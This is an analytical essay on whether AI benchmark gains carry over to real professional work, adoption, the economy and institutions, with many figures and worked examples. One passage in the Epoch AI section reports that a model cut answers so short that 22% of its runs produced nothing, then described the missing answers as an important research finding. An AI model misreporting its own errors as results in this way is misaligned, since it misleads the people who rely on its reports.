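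GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, is the source of the claim that AI does professional work a hundred times faster than experts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and compared AI and human results without knowing which was which. They rated the best 2025 model's work at least as highly as the human expert's in just under half of the tasks, about three times the share for 2024 models. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, AI lost mainly because it formatted results badly or did not follow instructions exactly.

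The hundredfold figure counts only the model's running time, so it is a poor guide to the whole job. Suppose an expert needs seven hours for a task and a model needs about four minutes, plus 20 minutes for someone to write instructions and an hour to check the result. If the result is always usable, the whole job takes 84 minutes, which is five times as fast as before. If the result is unusable half the time, and the expert then does the task from scratch, the job takes nearly five hours on average, which is only 1.4 times as fast. Raising the success rate from 50% to 85% would then save almost two and a half hours, while doubling the model's speed would save about two minutes.

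Models are not always that quick either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

#### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart describe the first full round, in October 2026, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another's work.

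The highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the work is 65% automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and every result would still have needed revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of its runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying. An ordinary benchmark couldn't catch this kind of mistake, because the model being tested doesn't design the experiment.

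In the second round, which Hong reported in November, no model met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195* that the two are level on the ECI. Two models can therefore score the same on a test index when one is clearly more useful at work, at least for the kind of work Epoch AI does.

The statement that no model passed any task is weaker than it sounds. Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining set will always make AI look unable to do the job.

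#### Why all-or-nothing scores lag behind

Customers and employers usually need a result that meets every important requirement, and most won't pay proportionally for a partial one. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of projects that would take people weeks, models have to combine information from thousands of emails, messages and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met all the criteria on only 3% of the tasks. It cost more than $31 a task, according to Artificial Analysis, which created the benchmark. The cheapest models cost a few cents a task but performed far worse.

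A low rate of complete success can hide steady progress. Suppose a project has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each one 84% of the time. It will meet all 20 in only 3% of projects. If the model improves to 97% on each requirement, it will meet all 20 in 54% of projects. On a test that gives partial credit, the same improvement would raise its score by only 13 points.

This also explains how test scores can rise for years with little effect on work, and then the gains seem to carry over all at once. The same improvement can look slow or very fast, depending on whether one counts requirements met or projects finished.

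### The Remote Labor Index and other broad measures

The strongest reply to the objection is that AI is also improving quickly on tests much closer to ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

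| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | best agent at release | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The middle figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest comes from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2.

At first, the index was one of the best illustrations of the objection. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues pointed out that GPT-5 scored 57 to 58% on a set of cognitive tests in ten areas but completed only 1.7% of the index's freelance projects. A year later, AI can complete about two in five of them to a professional standard.

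Part of the rise may come from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its files. The Center for AI Safety says it used stronger scaffolding for the models it tested in mid-2026. The reader's comment reports that 35.7% of the early failures were incomplete or malformed deliverables, which better software could often prevent. But even if every one of those failures had been a success, the automation rate would have risen only from 2.5% to about 37%. Since many of the repaired files would still have contained poor work, scaffolding of this kind can't account for most of the rise.

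Developers may also have trained their models specifically for freelance work. The scores would be misleading if they trained on the index's own projects, but training on thousands of other architectural drawings and animations would have made the models better at architecture and animation, which is what a client wants. The objection would then apply only to kinds of work for which developers hadn't yet collected examples. Training on a wide enough range of tasks is hard to distinguish from general progress, and the distinction hardly matters when comparing speed of progress on those tasks.

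Evidence from several independent sets of tasks is more useful than a high score on any one, especially for judging work outside the range that one set covers. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) asked workers to judge AI's performance on more than 3,000 tasks from their own jobs, and collected over 17,000 judgements. They tested whether AI capabilities arrive in "crashing waves", which suddenly cover a small set of tasks, or "rising tides", which lift performance on many tasks at once. They found strong evidence for rising tides and little for crashing waves, which contradicts the idea that AI's gains are confined to a few niches. However, the study covered only tasks that people can do in text.

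Scores have also risen on APEX-Agents, which tests AI agents on banking, law and consulting tasks that take people several hours. Data Phoenix's *A new benchmark backed by Mercor shows AI agents struggle* reported about 24% for the best models in early 2026, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* later listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%. Mercor revised the benchmark between the two reports, so some of the difference may come from changes in the tasks.

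Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over whole professions. A freelance project comes with a written brief, the necessary files and a client who knows roughly what to ask for. The tests cover many occupations, but within each one the tasks are the ones that are easiest to hand to a stranger.

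### Where progress is slower

Robots are far behind software. Margondai and colleagues cite the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Measuring how fast this figure is rising would require earlier results on the same tasks. But there are good reasons to expect slower progress than in programming. A robot that practises washing dishes needs real time and real dishes, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a programming exercise at once. Robots also constantly have to judge positions and directions in images, which was the most common source of error on Humanity's First Exam.

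AI is also poor at judging proposed research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. In a November repeat, two newer models scored close to chance and a third scored below it. Over the same months, AI solved a large share of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

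A research proposal takes longer to check than a proof. It may take years to find out whether the proposal was any good, and experts often disagree in the meantime. This makes it difficult to train models to have good judgement and to measure whether they are acquiring it. Models showed a related weakness in Epoch AI's November tests, where they preferred their own output to better work by people.

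A third area where AI does badly is long professional tasks that need deep expertise, though this may soon change. The College Fix's *Far from human-level* describes Agents' Last Exam, a set of more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. The leading models of mid-2026 completed less than a quarter of the test, and none completed any task in the hardest group. But a score of zero doesn't show whether models are getting closer to success, and the score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a year.

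### Level and rate

The Remote Labor Index can be used to compare how fast AI improves on real projects and on tests. As the automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, AI's odds of success grew about 27-fold, doubling in a little under three months on average. The higher figure comes from Fable 5.2, which is well ahead of other models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reach only about 21% in Anthropic's table, and by their scores the odds doubled every three to four months. METR's time horizon has recently doubled every 3.6 months, and in the simple version of METR's formula the odds of success grow in proportion to the horizon. AI has therefore been improving at animation and architecture about as fast as at METR's tasks, which mostly involve software.

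That suggests gains on narrow tests are some evidence about wider work. The tests of 2025 were an early and fairly accurate guide to later progress on work that people do on a computer from a clear brief.

The complaint that tests overstate AI's level is much better supported. Fable 5.2 shares the top of the ECI, yet it falls short of the professional on most freelance projects and did not meet Epoch AI's standard on any task. It is therefore usually premature to claim that AI has reached "human level" because it outscores experts on an exam, though a claim about how fast AI is improving can still be correct.

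Whether tests misstate the rate of progress depends on how far writers generalise from them. In the autumn of 2026, they misstated it for individual models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both went to the top of the ECI, but only Fable 5.2 improved on its predecessor at work done by Epoch AI's staff, if Epoch AI kept its tasks and standards the same between October and November. It scored 82%, up from 65% for Fable 5.1, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as GPT-6 Astra. The error could be much larger when writers apply a rate from software or mathematics to housework or to the choice of research projects, where nobody has measured a comparable rate.

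The automation rate on freelance projects, a broad measure, rose more than 16-fold in about a year, to 41.3%. That ratio is a poor guide to how much better AI became at freelance work, because the rate is capped at 100% and so cannot rise even threefold from here, however good the next models are.

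## How capability gains reach science, the economy and institutions

A model that can complete two in five freelance projects has no effect on the economy until clients use it. A company has to turn the model into a product, people have to learn when to rely on it, and organisations may have to rearrange their work. These stages can run at very different speeds, so any claim about the speed of progress depends on which stage is measured.

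The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan build their essay *AI as Normal Technology* on this distinction. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. They call the development of new AI methods invention and the development of products innovation. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, and it may require changes to organisations, social norms and laws. Slides of the same title by Narayanan illustrate the stages with software:

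| Stage | Example | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | large language models | benchmarks |
| Products | AI code editors | trials of how much a product helps its users |
| Early adoption | individuals creating simple apps | surveys of use |
| Adaptation | software personalised for each user | economic statistics |

METR's time horizon and the price of a fixed level of performance belong in the first row, and METR's trials with programmers belong in the second. A tenfold gain on a first-row measure does not imply a gain of any particular size in the last row.

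### The case for slow diffusion

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if models keep improving quickly. Part of their evidence comes from decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

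Safety is a major reason that organisations are slow to adopt AI, because complex models can fail in ways that their developers' tests miss. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting a diagnosis that the doctor had already made.

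Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little to raise factory productivity. The gains came once owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. That took new buildings, different training and more freedom for workers, and owners had to learn by experiment what worked.

Electrification shows that a very useful technology can take decades to produce large benefits, but AI won't necessarily take as long. A company can install new software without rebuilding its premises, although it still has to change contracts, responsibilities and habits. The evidence on prediction tools also applies poorly to work where mistakes are easy to find and correct. Within a few months in 2026, coding agents at OpenAI went from working fewer hours than the human staff to working about three times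 as many.

### Replies to the essay, and its authors' later position

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. This limited objection is sound, because anything that grows by a constant factor also looks slow while it is small.

A stronger reply is that AI could do some of the work of adaptation. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities, including the ability to manage other AI systems. Much of what slows diffusion is work that people do, such as connecting software or finding out how a particular office handles exceptions. An AI system that could learn a job as a new employee does would remove many of these delays. Kapoor and Narayanan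 are extremely sceptical that AI agents will be such "drop-in replacements" for workers.

More capable AI would not remove every delay. A regulator may still require human approval, and a patient's lungs take time to respond to a drug.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that their forecast does not depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change a reader's mind about it. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems build better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan repeats that their framework holds unless something like this breaks the pattern.

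In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

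This position is hard to refute with better benchmark scores, since it already allows for them. Evidence against it would have to come from the later stages, for example if companies reorganised around AI within a few years.

### AI and the personal computer

The best-known evidence of fast adoption is a survey of more than 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 39.4% of them had used generative AI by August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's release. The Harvard Gazette (2024) puts adoption at 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the personal computer after three, the earliest point the researchers could measure.

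Comparing adoption speeds requires the time each technology took to reach the same level, whereas saying that AI adoption was "twice as high" compares levels at different times. The PC reached 20% adoption after about 36 months. Generative AI passed 20% within its first 21 months, so its adoption was at least 1.7 times as fast as the PC's and, by the same reasoning, at least 1.1 times as fast as the internet's.

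#### Choosing a starting date

These figures depend on the start date chosen for each technology. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) counts from the first mass-market product, which is IBM's 1981 machine for the PC and ChatGPT for generative AI. But the Apple II and two other ready-made home computers went on sale in 1977, and OpenAI had fully released GPT-3 a year before ChatGPT.

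| PC counted from | AI counted from | AI's speed in reaching 20%, relative to the PC |
|---|---|---|
| IBM PC, 1981 | GPT-3, November 2021 | at least 1.1 |
| IBM PC, 1981 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | at least 1.7 |
| Apple II, 1977 | GPT-3, November 2021 | at least 2.5 |
| Apple II, 1977 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | at least 4 |

Generative AI is ahead on every choice of dates, but its lead ranges from barely noticeable to very large.

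#### Use and hours of use

The survey's 39.4% adoption figure gives the same weight to someone who once asked ChatGPT for a recipe as to a programmer who uses it all day. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the reported use amounts to only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. They argue that AI adoption may have been much slower than PC adoption if people spent many more hours on early PCs than they now spend using AI.

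The published version of the survey paper raises the estimates to 45% for overall use in late 2024 and 1–7% for the share of work hours assisted by AI. It also finds that adoption at work was faster than for the PC, whereas the working paper had found it was as fast. Even so, only 10% of employed people used generative AI every workday. A full comparison of intensity would also need the hours people spent on PCs in the early 1980s.

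More recent data show a similar gap between trying AI and relying on it. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of US adults used generative AI in May 2026, but only about a quarter of those users, or about 15% of adults, used it every day. Two surveys of use at work show growth towards 50%, while a third shows a decline.

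#### What people already owned

IBM's first PC cost over $1,500, while ChatGPT was free and ran on computers and phones that people already had. The slow spread of the PC and the internet therefore did a lot to speed up AI's early adoption. This advantage belongs in a comparison meant to estimate how soon AI will affect the world, but it makes the comparison misleading as a test of whether people now change their habits faster than they did in the 1980s.

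A popular chart with the same problem shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook, Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that social networks are of little use until a user's friends join, and that Netflix charged a subscription. ChatGPT's growth also slowed sharply, and a year later it had apparently only doubled to 200 million users.

They also distinguish making a capability available from getting people to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. GPT-5 then began choosing the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose sharply. This supports their distinction, but it also shows that a product change can sometimes remove a barrier to use almost at once.

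### From individual use to changed organisations

Estimates of how many companies use AI vary even more widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 88% of surveyed organisations use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, puts the figure at 18% of firms.

Much of the difference probably comes from which companies the surveys cover. Most American firms are small, and a firm with three employees counts as much in the 18% as one with 30,000. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it is 50 to 60%.

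Neither survey shows that companies have reorganised. In the Census survey, 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The AI Index found that companies used AI agents in fewer than 10% of cases in nearly every function in 2025. These figures predate most of the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, so they show how companies used much weaker agents.

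Integrating AI is also expensive. *AI Deployment and Productivity* (Nomura and Tatsumi, 2026) argues that adapting to AI may initially absorb part of companies' gains, and that statistics may measure the cost of this work badly. Suppose ten of a company's 100 employees spend a year rebuilding its procedures around AI, and the other 90 use AI to produce what all 100 used to. Output per employee has not changed, although AI has made the 90 about 11% more productive.

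### Amdahl's law

Even a company that uses AI well will speed up only some of its work. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the consequences in the 1960s, when he was considering how much extra processors could speed up a program. Amdahl's law is now usually written as:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole process.

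Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 60 of them 100-fold. Those 60 hours shrink to 36 minutes, but the other 40 remain, so the project takes 40.6 hours. It is about 2.5 times as fast as before. The formula gives the same result:

S = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/100) = 1 / 0.406 = 2.46

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole process if that part is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
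|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is fast at its part of the work, making it even faster saves little time. In the 100-hour project, another hundredfold gain would save about 36 minutes. Doing the other 40 hours of work twice as fast would save 20 hours, and the whole project would then be nearly five times as fast as originally.

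A very large ratio for one task can therefore be true and still imply little about the whole job. The limit is not permanent, because the formula assumes that people keep doing the same steps in the same order. A company that reorganises may drop some steps or do several at once. Factory owners reorganised in a similar way when they stopped arranging their machines around a central steam engine.

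### Drug development and rentosertib

Computers cannot directly speed up an unusually large part of drug development. One of the most advanced drugs found with AI is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for lung scarring. In September 2026, the company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* that the drug had entered a Phase 3 trial, the large, late test of whether a drug helps patients. The company called it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

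Suppose a typical drug takes ten years to develop, with four for discovery and laboratory work and six for human trials and approval. If AI made the first part 100 times faster, the drug would still take just over six years, making the whole process about 1.7 times as fast. If the first part were instant, the drug would still take six years.

The number of new drugs could increase greatly even if each one still takes a long time to reach approval. If AI finds ten times as many good candidates, companies can test them at the same time, provided they have enough money, doctors and patients. The first approvals would come no sooner, but there could eventually be ten times as many each year.

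Better drug candidates could also help without shortening any trials. If one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval and AI raises this to one in five, the same number of trials produces twice as many medicines. Amdahl's law leaves out this gain because it covers only time. One successful drug would be weak evidence that AI had raised the approval rate, since companies also found successful drugs before AI.

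Kapoor and colleagues use clinical trials to argue that finding a bottleneck should be the start of analysis. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could change their procedures. If trials and approval in the example took three years instead of six, the drug would take just over three years in total, so reform would save about as much time as using AI to find the drug.

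### Time saved and ideas untested

A survey of scientists suggests that bottlenecks are already moving. For *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) asked 637 American and British scientists how AI had affected their work. Nearly half used it every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week.

In a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work in 33 hours. If the scientists spent the saved time on more of the same work, they would get about 21% more done. But people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

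About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck.

A laboratory's backlog of untested ideas can grow even as its research speeds up. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test eight, so its backlog grows by two. If AI raises those numbers to 15 ideas and nine tests, the backlog grows by six a month, even though the laboratory is testing more. Whether it also discovers more depends on how well it chooses which nine ideas to test. On current evidence, AI is poor at judging research proposals, so it will help less with that choice than with producing ideas.

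More output can also slow progress. In a separate essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that scientists can read only a limited number of papers, so publishing many more makes unusual ideas easier to overlook. They also found that, even before generative AI, misuse of machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Both problems concern how scientists work, and more capable models could worsen them or help to solve them. Several projects already use AI to find mistakes in published papers.

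### Output and jobs

So far, AI has raised US economic output more through the building of data centres than through people using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that this construction has raised GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large investment because most of the money goes on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large".

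None of the 0.6% measures how useful AI is. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever finds a use for its chips.

The survey evidence helps explain why productivity gains are hard to see. In late 2024, users reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all work hours. If they had turned all the saved time into extra output, productivity would have risen by about 1.4% over the two years since ChatGPT's release, or 0.7 percentage points a year. Ordinary swings in productivity growth could easily hide a gain of that size. Some people surely used the time for something else, which would make the gain smaller.

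GDP also leaves out most of the value of free services. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers, beyond what they paid for it. That is nearly 0.6% of GDP, about as much as Furman's whole estimate. However, estimates of what people would pay for something free are much less reliable than sales records.

Studies of young workers' jobs disagree:

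- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it could see no fall in the total number of employees.
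- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the timing, because interest rates were also rising when ChatGPT appeared, and companies that expect slower growth often cut entry-level hiring first. Rising rates can't easily explain why exposed occupations did worse than others in France and the United States, unless those occupations were also more sensitive to rates or employers had hired too many people in them during the pandemic.

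Employment would be a poor measure of AI's speed even if the studies agreed, because a company that becomes twice as productive may dismiss staff, or it may lower its prices, sell more and hire.

### What slow economic effects can show

Weak productivity growth doesn't refute a claim that AI can do a particular task. It may only mean that few people use AI for the task, or that AI has sped up a small part of a longer process. Similarly, electric motors worked in 1900, but factories weren't yet suited to them, so productivity statistics couldn't show whether the motors worked.

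Economic results also reflect older AI models. If regulators approve rentosertib in 2030, the approval will be evidence about the AI that found the drug several years before its Phase 3 trial began. Productivity statistics for 2026 partly reflect decisions companies made based on models from 2024 and 2025.

People who believe in AI's capabilities can't blame every disappointing result on slow adoption. Their claim is easiest to test where the barriers to use are lowest. AI companies, for example, have the newest models, staff who know how to use them and little need for outside permission. If research at these companies didn't speed up after several years of heavy use, slow adoption would be a poor explanation. The same result in an old hospital system would be much weaker evidence about AI's capabilities.

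A delay and a speed limit have different long-term consequences. If every gain in capability reached the economy exactly five years late, output would eventually grow as fast as it would have without the delay. If 40% of the work couldn't be sped up, total speed would never rise more than 2.5-fold. Slow effects in the first few years are consistent with either pattern.

### Whether AI outpaces institutions

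Laws, courts and public agencies are part of the last stage, adaptation. They would fall behind in what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, when technology speeds up but people do not. To show the danger, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 running ten times as fast. It would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed they would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

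International AI policy in 2026 fits this argument. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A year would be very quick for a global agreement, but at the recent pace, METR's time horizon would grow tenfold in that time.

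The evidence from cryptography is more mixed. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new attack, found by a Claude model, on some of the mathematical problems behind encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Three days later, the US standards agency NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards (*NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*). Developing those standards took far longer, from a call for candidates in 2016 to the first final versions in 2024, and companies and governments still have to replace their old systems.

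The same agency can therefore take days over one task and years over another. It had experts ready to assess the new result, but developing a standard required years of public attempts to break the candidates. AI could speed up those attempts, as Claude's attack on HAWK showed, so future standards might take less time to develop.

Some delays have little to do with the limits of human thought. Kapoor and Narayanan observed in May 2026 that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures such as transparency rules and audits, which people with very different views of AI supported. They blame decades of accumulated procedures and opportunities to block a decision. A president can act alone much sooner, and they think this makes restrictions on AI companies more tempting than slower work on society's defences. In their view, institutions could speed up considerably if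 governments reformed them, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse put more weight on human speed itself.

#### Measuring institutional change

There is no standard measure of how fast institutions change, so a claim that AI improves "a hundred times faster than government" has no definite rate to compare against. Counting new laws would not provide such a measure, because ten trivial laws don't amount to more adaptation than one good law.

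Response time is easier to measure. Researchers could take similar problems and record when each became known, when an official first responded, when a binding rule took effect and when somebody first enforced it. They could then count how many times AI capability doubled during each delay. If a law takes two years, METR's time horizon doubles almost seven times at the recent pace, a hundredfold increase. On the older trend, it doubles a little over three times, an elevenfold increase.

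The effect of a hundredfold increase on the law would depend on how its rules are written. A rule that applies only to models above a fixed amount of training computation might miss the important ones within two years, while a rule requiring outside tests of every company's best model would still apply.

Surveys allow a rough comparison between how fast AI improves and how fast companies adopt it. Firms in the Census survey expected AI use to rise from 18% to 22% in six months. If they were right, the odds that a firm uses AI were doubling about every 17 months. In the simple version of METR's formula, AI's odds of success on METR's tasks double about every 3.6 months, which is nearly five times as fast. But a firm counts as a user even if it applies AI in only one function, and reorganising a whole business around AI probably takes much longer.
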